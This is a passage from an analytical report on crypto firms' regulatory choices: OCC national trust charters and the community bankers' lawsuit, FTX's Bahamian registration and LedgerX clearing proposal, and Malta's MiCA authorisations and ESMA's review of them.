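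The appeals court denied a rehearing in March 2026. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in November, according to ABA Banking Journal's *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition to review Federal Reserve master account lawsuit* (2026). The refusal ended Custodia's suit, but it is not a ruling on the merits, and courts in other regions could still disagree. Custodia's Wyoming charter remained valid throughout, but the firm did not get the Federal Reserve master account, which was the main thing it wanted from the charter.

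Kraken did better with the same charter. In March 2026 the Kansas City Fed gave it a limited account for 12 months. According to Steptoe's *Federal Reserve Requests Comment on Payment Account Proposal*, Federal Reserve governor Michelle Bowman confirmed that the account was a "pilot". The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, objected that the pilot preempted a public consultation on the same subject.

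On 19 May 2026, President Trump ordered a review of access for uninsured and nonbank firms. The next day, the Federal Reserve proposed a limited "payment account" that Reserve Banks would typically approve or refuse within 90 days. Eligibility would stay the same. The account would pay no interest, cap the holder's balance and give no access to Federal Reserve loans. Michael Barr, the governor who opposed United Texas Bank's conversion, also dissented from this proposal because he thought the safeguards against money laundering were too weak.

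The Federal Reserve (2026) also encouraged Reserve Banks to pause decisions on Tier 3 applicants until it had settled its policy. By mid-September, the 120-day deadline for the review ordered by the president had passed, and the Federal Reserve had published no conclusions (PYMNTS's *Fed Deadline Passes as Payment Access Debate Continues* (2026)). The pause does not cover Tier 2, so a firm with a state charter has one more reason to want a federal one. Kraken's parent, Payward, also applied for a national trust charter.

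### What a national trust charter permits and omits

A national trust bank is a national bank that the OCC limits to the operations of a trust company and related activities. These banks typically act as trustees or executors and safeguard clients' assets. The OCC supervises about 60 of them, most of which are traditional and uncontroversial. For a crypto firm, the charter falls between a state licence and a full bank charter.

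| Route | Main supervisor | Takes deposits? | Federal deposit insurance? | Federal Reserve supervises the parent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York BitLicense | New York | No | No | No |
| OCC fintech charter (never issued) | OCC | No | No | No |
| Wyoming special-purpose charter | Wyoming | Yes, but may not lend them | Optional | Generally no |
| National trust charter | OCC | A few do | A few have it | Generally no |
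| Full national bank | OCC | Yes | Yes | Generally yes |

In Duke University's *Why the OCC's Stablecoin Charter Push Is Illegal* (2026), Lee Reiners, a lecturing fellow at Duke and a critic of the policy, writes that trust banks generally avoid stress tests, the duty to serve poorer communities, and the rules that force regulators to act as a bank's capital falls. He also writes that because their parent companies are usually not bank holding companies, no federal supervisor looks at the whole corporate group. American Banker's *Is the OCC stretching trust charters too far?* adds that trust banks pay no deposit insurance premiums.

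Many of these rules exist because ordinary banks lend out insured deposits, and a trust bank that neither takes insured deposits nor makes loans has less need of them. The objection is that a stablecoin resembles a deposit, since its holder expects a dollar back on demand. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it held $3.3 billion of the reserves behind Circle's stablecoin, USDC. USDC fell to about 87 cents and recovered after the government guaranteed all the bank's deposits. Circle was operating under state licences, so the episode is not evidence against federal trust charters, but it does show that a run on a stablecoin can end with public support. The payment account proposed by the Federal Reserve would help only a little, because its balance would be capped too low to hold billions in reserves.

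Anchorage Digital was the first crypto firm to get the charter, in January 2021, days before the first Trump administration ended. It had been a South Dakota trust company and wanted to hold assets for investment advisers, who must use a qualified custodian. The OCC let it continue most of its existing business nationwide, under capital and liquidity requirements negotiated for that firm alone. In 2022 the OCC placed Anchorage under a consent order for weak controls against money laundering, and lifted it in August 2025. Defenders of early licensing can fairly point out that the OCC found the weakness because it had the right to inspect the firm.

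Paxos and Protego received conditional approvals soon after Anchorage did, but neither opened a national trust bank under those approvals. A conditional approval lets a firm start preparing, but the firm must meet the OCC's conditions before it can open.

### The rush after 2025

Congress made the charter much more valuable in July 2025 with the GENIUS Act, the first federal law on stablecoins. Reiners explains that a company can issue stablecoins through a subsidiary of an insured bank, under a state regime, or with federal approval, which is open to uninsured national trust banks. State regimes effectively limit an issuer to $10 billion in circulation. Circle was already far above that limit, so it could hardly have stayed under New York's regime alone. A large issuer that seeks a federal licence is therefore only partly choosing its regulator, because the Act restricts its alternatives.

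On 12 December 2025 the OCC conditionally approved five trust banks. Circle and Ripple were setting up new banks, while BitGo, Fidelity Digital Assets and Paxos were converting companies that already had state trust charters. The OCC gave Circle final approval on 10 July 2026. BitGo, Fidelity and Paxos were still waiting in early August, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Coinbase received final approval in November, although the Independent Community Bankers of America, the trade association for small banks, had asked the OCC to rescind or suspend its conditional approval while New York was suing a Coinbase subsidiary over prediction markets (ICBA (2026)).

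Circle's bank needs only $6.05 million in minimum capital, which looks tiny next to the tens of billions of dollars in reserves that Reiners compares it with. The comparison is a little unfair, because the bank manages those reserves for a separate Circle company that issues the tokens. The bank's capital covers its own mistakes, and the reserves are token holders' main protection. But the criticism would be much stronger if the OCC adopts its proposal to let trust banks issue stablecoins themselves and opt for individually set capital requirements.

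It is also unclear who would handle a failure. The FDIC normally takes over failed banks, but it does not insure most trust banks. That would leave the OCC to take over the uninsured ones, and it has not acted as receiver for a failed national bank since the FDIC's creation in 1933. The GENIUS Act sends failed stablecoin issuers to bankruptcy court, and Reiners argues that nobody knows how bankruptcy would fit with the OCC's powers.

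The federal charter has not yet replaced state licences for the firms that got it. Circle and Ripple both kept their New York authorisations, and a New York trust company still issues Ripple's stablecoin. New York's supervisors are among the most demanding in the field, so a firm that only wanted lenient treatment would have had reason to leave. But the two firms may also have kept their New York licences because institutional customers already know them and because they are a useful fallback if a court cancels the federal charter. The three converting firms plan to give up their state charters.

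A federal charter displaces only some state law. Preemption protects the bank, but a sister company that runs an exchange generally still has to follow state consumer law. Even for the bank, the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act displaces a state consumer law mainly when the law would prevent or significantly interfere with the bank's powers, a test that still leads to lawsuits. In August 2026 a group of states sued the OCC for preempting state laws that require banks to pay interest on mortgage escrow accounts. In the complaint, the Oregon Department of Justice (2026) cited an 1869 Supreme Court opinion that state law governs most of a national bank's daily business. The case does not involve trust charters, but the result could affect how much a trust bank saves by having one.

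### The argument over "fiduciary"

Whether the OCC may issue these charters depends largely on a sentence that Congress added to the National Bank Act in 1978. The OCC had chartered a trust-only bank in New Jersey, a competing bank had sued, and a district judge had ruled that the OCC lacked the power to do so. Congress then provided that a national bank is not illegal merely because the OCC has limited it to the operations "of a trust company and activities related thereto". The amendment covered both existing and future charters, so an appeals court upheld the New Jersey charter in 1979.

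The current dispute is about what a trust company does. A fiduciary must manage property for another person's benefit, as a trustee does. Until 2026, the OCC's regulation referred to special-purpose banks that limit themselves to "fiduciary activities". In January 2026, a month after approving the five firms, the OCC proposed replacing that phrase with the wording of the 1978 statute. The change took effect on 1 April.

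The OCC maintains that it has only clarified a confusing phrase. It argues that "trust" and "fiduciary" must mean different things, because Congress wrote "trust company" in the 1978 sentence and "fiduciary powers" in another section, and a third statute exempts institutions acting in a "trust or fiduciary capacity". It also points out that national trust banks already hold nearly $2 trillion in custody and safekeeping accounts, although it generally does not consider custody, the safekeeping of someone else's assets, to be a fiduciary activity. Each activity must still have a basis elsewhere in banking law.

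The state supervisors reply that Congress authorised three kinds of institution: ordinary banks for banking, trust companies for fiduciary work, and bankers' banks for serving other banks. They say a trust company may do other things to support its trust business, but fiduciary work has to predominate. CSBS warns that the OCC's broader view of its powers would let it charter a national bank that only ran a courier or internet service, because the OCC has allowed national banks to provide both. The Bank Policy Institute similarly argues that "related" activities can add to a trust business but cannot replace it.

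The custody figure is good evidence that trust banks may do some non-fiduciary work, but the state supervisors accept incidental custody in their letter. They disagree with the OCC over how much non-fiduciary work is allowed, and neither side's answer is in the text of the statute. Congress did not write "predominantly", as the supervisors would like, and the OCC's reading sets no obvious limit on such work. One supporter of the rule asked the OCC to confirm that a trust bank need not do any fiduciary work, while the state supervisors asked it to require that fiduciary work predominate. The OCC declined both requests and will decide case by case. Davis Polk's *OCC clarifies scope of activities permissible for national trust banks* describes the question of a minimum amount of fiduciary work as still open.

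This caution gives the OCC some protection, because a court could hardly strike down a regulation for repeating the words of the statute. It protects the chartered firms much less, because a judge could leave the regulation in place and still find that a particular bank is not a trust company. A firm that mostly holds institutional clients' assets is close to the traditional trust business, while one that mainly issues stablecoins or handles payments for an exchange is further from it.

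### The community bankers' suit

The Independent Community Bankers of America sued the OCC on 2 October 2026, arguing that the agency is exceeding its statutory authority by granting trust charters to crypto companies (Williams, 2026, *ICBA sues OCC over trust charters*). No court had ruled on the claim by early December.

Small banks have a commercial interest in the outcome, since customers may move money out of their accounts and into stablecoins. American Banker's *ICBA urges OCC to halt Kraken parent's trust charter bid* also describes a more specific worry from the association's counsel, Mickey Marshall. He worries that a trust bank could manage a stablecoin's reserves, keep them at the Federal Reserve and offer customers a product that works like a bank account. Each step might be lawful alone, but together they would create the equivalent of a bank that isn't subject to a bank's rules.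 The balance cap in the Federal Reserve's proposal would block much of the second step, if the final version keeps it.

The banks have a better chance of getting a ruling on the merits than New York had with the fintech charter, because these charters already exist and American courts have often allowed banks to challenge licences that let others compete with them. The banks also benefit from the Supreme Court's 2024 ruling that ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of deferring to agencies' reasonable interpretations of ambiguous laws. Sanneh (2026), in *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge*, reported that the change makes the plaintiffs' argument easier and that the suit threatens 21 national trust charters. The OCC has acknowledged that courts must use their own judgment about its authority.

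Even if the banks win, the ruling might come too late to return things to how they were before the charters. Reiners thinks a future administration should revoke any charter that the OCC granted unlawfully, but he also observes that regulators become reluctant to reverse course once firms have built their businesses around a charter. The Biden administration was much more wary of crypto than its predecessor, yet it left Anchorage's charter in place even while the firm was under a consent order. The judges in the community bankers' case will face a similar problem with 21 charters, some held by firms with customers nationwide.

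## FTX, the Bahamas and the US derivatives regulator

FTX, a crypto exchange that Sam Bankman-Fried founded in 2019, did not need a bank charter and made most of its money from customers outside the United States. In the second half of 2021 it chose two regulators. It registered a subsidiary in the Bahamas under a new law written for crypto firms, and it bought LedgerX, a small American company that already held licences from the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of futures and other derivatives. Both arrangements ended soon after FTX collapsed in November 2022, and customers of the two businesses fared very differently.

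### What the Bahamas required

The Securities Commission of The Bahamas began work on a crypto law in 2018 and studied thirteen other jurisdictions, including Malta, which was then setting up crypto licences. The resulting law, the Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, took effect in December 2020. An applicant had to submit a business plan with three years of projections, details of its owners and chief executive, and its trading rules if it ran an exchange. Once registered, it had to act honestly, stay solvent and have effective arrangements for protecting clients' money. An exchange also needed a physical presence in the country and paid $15,000 a year to renew its registration. The Commission aimed to finish each registration within 30 days of receiving a complete application.

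The act left much of the detail to later rules, and some of the most important ones did not exist when FTX arrived. In a policy statement numbered for 2022, *The Bahamas' Approach to the Regulation of Digital Asset Businesses* (2023), the Commission said it had set no capital requirement, though a firm had to show that its board had discussed how much capital it needed. Firms could trade on their own account without restriction. The Commission expected them to keep clients' assets off their own balance sheets, but it listed segregating those assets as a subject for future updates. Its plan for on-site examinations covered governance, money-laundering controls, staff qualifications, transaction records and complaints, but its listed aims did not include comparing the assets a firm held with what it owed its customers.

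FTX Digital Markets, the Bahamian subsidiary, was formed on 22 July 2021. Sixty days later FTX (2021) announced its registration and described the act as a way to expand "in a compliant manner". The subsidiary's chief executive, Ryan Salame, came from Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm, and 50 employees had asked to transfer, according to Blockworks' *FTX to Establish ‘Substantial Presence’ in the Bahamas*. FTX had been based in Hong Kong, and the trade site CoinGeek reports that people cited the new act as the reason for the move. It also reports that the Bahamian prime minister called FTX's arrival "proof that we are headed in the right direction".

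FTX could have gone elsewhere, since several of the places the Commission had studied also licensed crypto firms. The registration displaced very little law, because it carried no passport and other countries could still apply their own rules to FTX's dealings with their residents. FTX gained a legal base and a regulator it could name to customers and investors.

### What the Commission could and could not see

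FTX Digital Markets belonged to FTX Trading, a company incorporated in Antigua and Barbuda. After the collapse, the Bahamian attorney general, Ryan Pinder, stressed that the subsidiary was the only one of more than 100 FTX companies under Bahamian regulation. Kitco's *Bahamas AG says FTX is under civil and criminal investigation* (2022) quotes Pinder as saying "Alameda Research is not regulated in the Bahamas". This partly defends the Commission, but it reflects badly on the licence, because the customers' money went to Alameda.

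Evidence at Bankman-Fried's criminal trial showed that many customers who wired dollars to FTX were paying into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. FTX's software also let Alameda's balance go far below zero and exempted it from the automatic sales that closed other customers' losing positions. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in November 2023 for diverting billions of dollars of customer money, according to ABA Journal. An examiner who asked for a full list of assets and debts to customers might have noticed the gap, though FTX might have supplied a false list. FTX's new managers found a "pervasive lack of records" and no complete list of employees, according to Fortune (2023), and records that poor should have been easier to spot than a well-hidden fraud.

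The Securities Commission of The Bahamas moved quickly once the trouble was public. FTX stopped most withdrawals on 8 November 2022. Two days later the Commission suspended the subsidiary's registration and asked the Bahamian Supreme Court to put it into provisional liquidation. The Commission's *Securities Commission Statement on Transfer Motion* (2022) describes this as the first action anywhere against an FTX company. On 12 November the Commission obtained a court order to move digital assets into wallets under its control. FTX's new American management, which had put the rest of the group into bankruptcy in Delaware on 11 November, attacked the transfer. The Commission called the allegations "intemperate and inaccurate". The two sides later settled.

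The Commission later claimed $221.55 million in penalties from the subsidiary for breaking the 2020 act and a financial reporting law. In January 2025 a judge approved an agreement that ranked this claim behind others, according to the Securities Commission of The Bahamas (2025). The Bahamas had by then replaced the 2020 act with the *Digital Assets and Registered Exchanges Act, 2024*, which has a section on exchanges that hold customers' assets. The Commission had proposed that section after the collapse.

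### Buying a licensed company

Buying LedgerX gave FTX a faster way into the American derivatives market than a new application would have. According to the FIA, the futures industry's trade body, LedgerX had held three CFTC registrations since 2017, one each for running an exchange, a swaps trading platform and a clearinghouse. A clearinghouse stands between the buyer and seller of a contract and pays the winner even if the loser defaults. FTX's American arm completed the purchase in October 2021, in a deal worth about $300 million.

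LedgerX customers already dealt with its clearinghouse directly, but they had to deposit enough to cover their largest possible loss. In December 2021 FTX asked the CFTC to amend the clearing registration so that customers could trade on margin, depositing only a fraction of that amount.

In most American futures trading, a broker stands between the customer and the clearinghouse. The broker checks the customer's credit, collects the margin and asks for more when the market moves against the customer. If the customer cannot pay, the broker must, and brokers also contribute to a shared fund that covers a large default. FTX proposed to do without the broker:

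1. The customer opens an account at the clearinghouse and deposits collateral in advance. The only financial test is whether the customer can post the margin.
2. Software checks every 30 seconds, day and night, whether the collateral still covers the position.
3. If the collateral falls below a set minimum, the software closes the position a tenth at a time until the rest is covered.
4. If the market cannot absorb these trades, firms that have agreed in advance take over the position.
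5. A fund of $250 million, which FTX promised to provide from its own money, covers any remaining loss.

Suppose a farmer sells wheat futures worth $50,000 to lock in a price, and deposits $5,000. Overnight the price rises by 8 per cent. The farmer has lost $4,000 on the futures but gained about as much on the wheat in the field, so the hedge is working. A broker would phone in the morning and ask for more money. With only $1,000 of collateral left and a 5 per cent minimum, FTX's software would have to close more than half the position during the night. The farmer would then be only partly protected, and if the price fell back, would still have the loss on the closed futures.

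FTX reasonably answered that slow margin calls let losses grow, and that the broker or other members of the clearinghouse may end up paying for them. FTX's own customers could never owe more than they had deposited. FTX also wanted to use the model for crypto, which trades all night, not for wheat.

### The hearing in May 2022

The House Agriculture Committee, which oversees the CFTC, held a hearing on the proposal on 12 May 2022. The fiercest opponent was Terry Duffy, chief executive of CME Group, the largest American futures exchange. CME Group (2022) called the plan "risk management light" and warned that it could remove up to $170 billion of loss-absorbing capital, most of which belongs to brokers, from the market. Duffy also objected to the loss of ordinary credit checks. Intercontinental Exchange, another big exchange owner, also opposed the plan.

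The brokers seem to have been less hostile, although the plan would have bypassed them. Markets Media counted the FIA among the plan's defenders, while the FIA's account, *US Congress questions industry on merits and risks of FTX's non-intermediated model* (2022), mainly reports lawmakers' questions about the wider effects. One worry was that the model would spread to farm products. The Seam's *House Ag Committee Holds FTX Hearing* reports that Duffy told the committee CME would have to offer something similar if the CFTC approved FTX's version. David Scott, the committee's chairman, feared that approval could upset agreements under which the EU and the UK accept American clearing rules as equivalent to their own, a remark quoted in FindKnowDo's *House Ag Committee Considers FTX Proposal and its Impact on Clearing*.

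CME was an incumbent defending a profitable business, as RCA was when it warned against FM radio, so the CFTC had reason to discount what it said. But Duffy's prediction that rivals would copy the model was a reason to write a general rule first. Bankman-Fried took the opposite view. SIFMA's *House Ag FTX Hearing* (2022) records the claim that the proposal needed no rulemaking, hearing or 60-day comment period. That may have been legally right, since FTX was only asking to amend one company's registration, but skipping those steps would have let one company's application settle a question for the whole market.

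The CFTC took comments on FTX's application anyway and extended the deadline. Its chairman, Rostin Behnam, later told senators that there had been ten meetings with Bankman-Fried's team over fourteen months, all about the application. FTX withdrew it on 11 November 2022, the day it filed for bankruptcy, and the CFTC never ruled on it, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Senate Ag FTX Collapse Hearing* (2022). If the CFTC had approved the plan that spring, customers trading on margin would have relied on a default fund from a group that was already misusing other customers' money.

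### The bill that FTX supported

The CFTC had licensed LedgerX and supervised derivatives closely, but in the spot market, where people buy and sell the coins themselves, it could act only against fraud and manipulation. The Digital Commodities Consumer Protection Act, which the leaders of the Senate Agriculture Committee introduced in August 2022, would have made the CFTC the main regulator of spot trading in crypto that counted as a commodity. Trading platforms would have had to register, protect customers' assets and control conflicts of interest. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) would have kept its authority over tokens that counted as securities.

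Bankman-Fried, a large political donor, promoted the bill in Washington, and *CFTC chair defends under-fire crypto bill following FTX debacle* describes it as "championed by" the FTX founder. One obvious attraction was that the alternative regulator, the SEC, was bigger and, under its chairman at the time, Gary Gensler, treated most crypto tokens as securities. Supporters of decentralised finance, meaning trading through software that no single company runs, opposed the bill because they feared it would impose duties that only a company like FTX could meet. Behnam rejected the perception that the CFTC was the more lenient agency, according to The Block's *CFTC Chair Behnam walks fine line during Congress' first FTX hearing*.

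At a Senate hearing on 1 December 2022, Behnam said that the CFTC could not have prevented FTX's collapse with its existing powers, even if FTX had been a registered American exchange, but that it could have done so with more authority and a daily view of where customers' money was. The bill gives his claim some support, because its rules would have forbidden much of what FTX was doing. But the exchange that failed was offshore and officially closed to Americans, so the bill would have protected its customers only if FTX had chosen to bring that business under American supervision.

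### Four businesses under one owner

FTX collapsed in just over a week. On 2 November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX was roughly $8 billion short. LedgerX did not file for bankruptcy. Patel reports in *CFTC Chair Behnam Urges Congress to Act on Digital Assets* that Behnam presented it as an example of successful regulation, with customer property that "remains secure".

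| Business | Supervisor | Protection of customers' assets | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTX.com, partly run from the Bahamas | Securities Commission of The Bahamas, for one subsidiary | "Effective arrangements" | Billions missing, liquidation |
| FTX US | Mainly state money-transmitter regulators | Varied by state | Bankruptcy |
| FTX Japan | Japan's Financial Services Agency | Separate from the firm's own, mostly kept offline | Bankruptcy, but withdrawals resumed in February 2023 |
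| LedgerX | CFTC | Segregated, with positions fully backed | Stayed open, later sold |

The same people controlled all four, so the owners' honesty can hardly explain the difference. Customers did better where the rules specified where their assets had to be and a supervisor checked. This was not limited to the CFTC, since customers in Japan, under a different regulator, also got their money out.

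Other factors could explain part of the difference. LedgerX was small, and it already had its own staff, systems and compliance habits when FTX bought it. Customers' deposits fully backed its contracts, so it had no credit losses to hide. Alameda may also have had less reason to take money from it because FTX.com held so much more. But the licence required full backing, and FTX was asking the CFTC to relax that requirement.

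The comparison therefore supports detailed custody rules more strongly than it supports any one agency. Behnam's evidence is consistent with this, since the CFTC protected LedgerX's customers under one set of powers but admitted that it could not have protected FTX's customers under another. The choice of regulator still mattered because FTX could pick a jurisdiction with unfinished custody rules and keep most of the group outside that regulator's authority.

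Most FTX.com customers did better than expected in 2022. Under a bankruptcy plan that took effect in January 2025, they were due the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, plus interest. Bitcoin had risen about sixfold in the meantime, so customers who had held bitcoin received far less than their coins were then worth. FTX's creditors also lost on LedgerX, which the estate sold for $50 million. Bloomberg Law's *FTX Bankruptcy Examiner Recommends Probe of LedgerX Sale* (2024) reported that the court-appointed examiner, Robert Cleary, recommended a new investigation of that sale.

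### The market-structure bills of 2025 and 2026

The 2022 bill expired with that Congress, but its central idea survived in the Digital Asset Market Clarity Act (CLARITY Act), which passed the House in July 2025. The act would divide oversight of crypto between the SEC and the CFTC and create a process for certifying a blockchain as "mature", after which its token would move from the SEC to the CFTC (Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*). A token's developers would thus have some influence over when they changed regulator. The bill would also require exchanges to segregate customers' assets, which FTX.com had failed to do.

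In the Senate the bill grew to more than 600 pages. NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026) reports that critics thought the industry wanted a larger role for the CFTC to avoid heavy scrutiny, which crypto executives denied. The CFTC is still far smaller than the SEC, so even good custody rules would depend on whether it had enough staff to check compliance. On 15 September 2026 a motion to take up the bill failed by 49 votes to 50. Senator Cynthia Lummis, a leading supporter, accused Democrats of rejecting custody standards that would protect customers, although EconoTimes' *Senate Vote Leaves CLARITY Act Pending as Lummis Cites Custody Rules* (2026) notes that senators never voted separately on those provisions. The bill will expire on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first, and Democrats, most of whom opposed it in the Senate, won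 control of the next Congress in November (Daodu, *Does the CLARITY Act Die on January 3?*, 2026).

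## Malta's early crypto licences and the EU single market

FTX's Bahamian registration gave it no right to serve customers in other countries, but a crypto firm licensed in one European Union member state can serve customers in all the others. Malta, a country of just over half a million people, passed a crypto law six years before the EU's own rules took effect, and some of the world's largest exchanges then chose it as their European base. Regulators in the countries where most of those firms' customers live doubted that Malta had checked the firms carefully enough.

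### One approval for the whole EU

The Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) covers crypto-asset service providers, meaning the exchanges, brokers and custodians that trade or hold crypto for customers. Its rules for them took effect on 30 December 2024. A new firm goes through four steps:

1. It sets up a registered office in one member state and applies to that state's financial regulator. It must do part of its business there and have at least one director who lives in the EU, but most of its customers can be elsewhere.
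2. The regulator checks the firm's owners, managers, business plan, technology and arrangements for customers' assets. It has 40 working days to decide once the application is complete.
3. The authorised firm tells its home regulator which other countries it wants to serve, and the home regulator passes this on to the host regulators within ten working days.
4. The firm can start serving those countries no later than 15 days after it gave notice.

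The home regulator's check is therefore the only one before the firm opens to customers across the EU. Hogan Lovells' *MICA CASP authorisations* describes national regulators as having "a significant gatekeeping role for the single market".

Firms already operating lawfully under national rules could continue for up to 18 months while they applied for MiCA authorisation. Each country could shorten this period, and the Netherlands allowed only six months. MiCA also let countries offer a simplified application to firms that already held a national licence, so an early licence kept some of its value under the new law. In December 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) told firms still without authorisation to have plans ready for an orderly closure, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA statement on MiCA transitional measures* (2025). The transition ended on 1 July 2026,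 and the French securities regulator, the AMF, reminded firms that only those with a MiCA authorisation can provide crypto services in France since then.

### Malta's head start

Malta's government decided in 2017 to make blockchain businesses a new pillar of the economy. Christopher Buttigieg, the head of supervision at the Malta Financial Services Authority (MFSA), told BusinessNow.mt that crypto companies were already arriving. The MFSA's board advised the government to regulate them because of the risks of fraud, hacking and money laundering. The Virtual Financial Assets Act followed in 2018. Its drafters borrowed from EU laws on investments and market abuse, so Maltese licensees followed rules quite similar to MiCA's long before MiCA applied.

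The law brought Malta publicity before licensing began in 2020. Binance, already one of the largest exchanges, announced in March 2018 that it would move to Malta, but the MFSA said publicly in February 2020 that it had not authorised the company. Buttigieg said that more than 180 crypto companies had registered in Malta and only 13 ended up with a licence. This is some evidence that Malta did not license every company that wanted a licence, although the count does not separate firms the MFSA turned down from firms that left without finishing an application.

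Malta was among the fastest countries to act once MiCA took effect. OKX and Crypto.com, two large exchanges that already held Maltese licences, received MiCA authorisations there before the end of January 2025, and Gemini received one that August. Gemini is the clearest example of a firm choosing its regulator, because it had registered in Ireland in 2022 and planned to make Dublin its European base before it picked Malta. Coinbase also dropped a plan to use Ireland, but chose Luxembourg.

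MiCA's text is the same everywhere it applies, so none of these firms could get a lighter rulebook by moving. They could still get a faster decision, a regulator that already knew them, and perhaps an easier examination. State and federal examiners in the United States graded the same banks differently on the same scale, so an easier examination is a realistic possibility.

*Europe's Financial Watchdog Probes Malta Over Fast-Track MiCA Authorizations* (2025) reports that shortly after Malta cleared the exchange OKX in advance, OKX revealed a $500 million settlement in the United States, where it had pleaded guilty to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business.

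### ESMA's review of one approval

In April 2025 ESMA's board, on which the national regulators sit, launched a fast-track review of one Maltese authorisation. Staff from ESMA, the European Banking Authority and national regulators carried it out. ESMA published a summary on 10 July without naming the firm, so nobody can safely attribute the findings to OKX or any other exchange.

| What the reviewers examined | Grade for the MFSA |
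|---|---|
| Staff, expertise and organisation | Fully meeting expectations |
| Supervision after the approval | Largely meeting expectations |
| The approval itself | Partially meeting expectations |

*ESMA Peer Review Finds Malta's MFSA Rushed Crypto Firm Authorisation Under MiCA* (Low, 2025) reports that the reviewers thought the MFSA had looked too lightly at the firm's plans for growth and for taking on customers, its conflicts of interest, its governance, and the technology and custody arrangements that protect customers' coins. BusinessNow.mt also lists controls against money laundering. The firm had not finished fixing the problems behind earlier enforcement cases, and other cases were still pending when the MFSA approved it.

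The reviewers also could not see why the MFSA had not made the firm fix its key deficiencies before approval, according to Agence Europe's *ESMA identifies where Maltese regulator failed in issuing authorisation*. This is probably the most serious criticism, because a regulator has the most influence over a firm while the firm is waiting for approval. Afterwards the regulator has to find a breach and act on it, while the firm is adding customers in up to 27 countries.

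The review covered one approval, which ESMA did not pick at random, so it is weak evidence about Malta's other approvals. It also cannot show whether Malta was laxer than other EU countries, because the reviewers did not examine a German or French approval in the same way. ESMA addressed its recommendations to every national regulator, evidently because it thought others could make the same mistakes. The recommendations included judging a business plan by the size the firm expects to reach, checking how far the firm depends on other companies in its group, and making sure it can block malicious transactions.

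### Malta's reply

The MFSA (2025) welcomed the review and said it confirmed that Malta was "largely meeting expectations" overall. The authority attributed its speed to seven years of experience with crypto firms. Buttigieg told BusinessNow.mt that the authority's staff had grown from 230 in 2018 to 550, and that it would carry out all the recommendations by the end of September 2025.

Malta's top grade for staff and expertise supports part of this defence. It licensed early and by 2025 had a team that knew the industry, as defenders of early licensing say should happen. But the overall grade is too generous, because other countries depend much more on Malta's approvals than on its recruitment, and the approval got the lowest of the three grades.

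The MFSA also pointed to more than 200 inspections, 134 enforcement actions and €926,485 in penalties, taken from its annual report. These figures appear to cover all the firms it supervises, not just crypto. The penalties average less than €7,000 per enforcement action, though the MFSA says it prefers to make firms fix problems and fines them only where necessary.

Its chief executive, Kenneth Farrugia, hoped the review would give "further confidence to those considering licensing in Malta". Buttigieg said the improvements would make Malta better at both attracting and supervising companies. An authority that wants to attract the firms it assesses has the same conflict of interest as an American bank supervisor that is funded by fees, and other financial centres have it too.

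### What the number of licences shows

Germany and the Netherlands each had more authorised firms than Malta in ESMA's public register at the end of 2025. The German total includes banks, which only have to notify their regulator before they offer crypto services.

The register lists only approved firms, but a regulator's leniency also depends on how many firms were not approved. Suppose one country receives 12 applications and approves all of them, while another receives 90 and approves 30. The second country has issued more licences but turned away two thirds of its applicants. Even an approval rate could mislead, because weak firms may not apply to a regulator known to be strict. A fair comparison would need the number of applications, refusals and withdrawals, the conditions attached to approvals, and a record of later problems at the approved firms.

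The number of licences also doesn't reflect the size of the firms. The regulators of France, Austria and Italy cite an ESMA estimate that the ten largest platforms handle 90 per cent of crypto trading (AMF, FMA and Consob's *European Crypto-Asset Markets' Framework*). One authorisation for a global exchange can therefore matter more to customers than dozens for local brokers. Malta's total was modest, but it included several global exchanges, and almost all their EU customers live outside Malta. If Malta's checks were too light, residents of other countries would bear most of the harm, though this does not prove that the checks were light.

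### The host countries respond

Marie-Anne Barbat-Layani, the head of France's AMF, told Reuters in September 2025 that crypto platforms were "doing their regulatory shopping all over Europe" in search of a weak link. She said France might refuse to honour other countries' licences, a step she compared to an "atomic weapon" and called legally very complex. She did not name any firm that France might block (interview reprinted in The Standard as *France threatens to block crypto licence passporting in EU regulatory fight*).

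On 15 September the AMF published a joint paper with its Austrian and Italian counterparts, the FMA and Consob. They wrote that large platforms were using the passport to serve the whole EU from one member state, which was "legitimate in itself" but could lead national regulators to compete for firms. They made four proposals:

- ESMA should directly supervise the most significant crypto firms, much as the European Central Bank supervises the largest banks in the euro area.
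- Brokers in the EU should send customers' orders only to platforms that follow MiCA or equivalent rules.
- Firms should pass an independent cybersecurity audit before authorisation and repeat it regularly.
- Issuers of new tokens other than stablecoins might file their documents once, with ESMA, instead of with national regulators.

The proposal about brokers addresses a gap like the one in FTX's structure. A customer in Rome may open an account with an EU-licensed broker that passes orders to a related exchange outside the EU. The trade then takes place where MiCA's rules against market abuse do not apply and EU regulators cannot easily see the records.

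The audit proposal shows that MiCA sometimes limits how strict a national regulator can be. A French law of 2019 had let the AMF require such audits, but the three regulators report that the European Commission, which proposes and enforces EU law, thinks MiCA does not allow a regulator to demand cybersecurity certification before authorisation. France therefore lost part of its own protection, even for firms that apply to the AMF.

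France and Italy have many more crypto customers than Malta, and regulators in large countries may want more influence over firms that chose to settle elsewhere. Austria is a less obvious critic, since it had authorised the global exchange Bybit in May 2025 and stood to lose supervision of it if ESMA took over.

### Whether a country can refuse the passport

Under MiCA, a host regulator cannot turn away a newly authorised firm because it disagrees with the home regulator's decision. It can act later, under an article on precautionary measures, if it has clear grounds to suspect irregularities in the firm's activities, but it must first notify the home regulator and ESMA. If the home regulator's response does not end the irregularities and they amount to a breach of MiCA, the host can take its own measures to protect customers, including barring the firm from its territory. The home regulator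 can then take the dispute to ESMA, which can settle it with a binding decision.

In the AMF's *The French, Austrian and Italian markets authorities call for a stronger European framework* (2025), the three regulators warned that without reform they could be "forced to resort to" these measures. The threat has a legal basis, but the power is narrow. To act, France would have to find something wrong in the firm's own conduct, not just a rushed approval, though it could well do so at a firm with weak custody or anti-money-laundering controls. The procedure is also slow, and the firm can keep taking on French customers while the regulators correspond.

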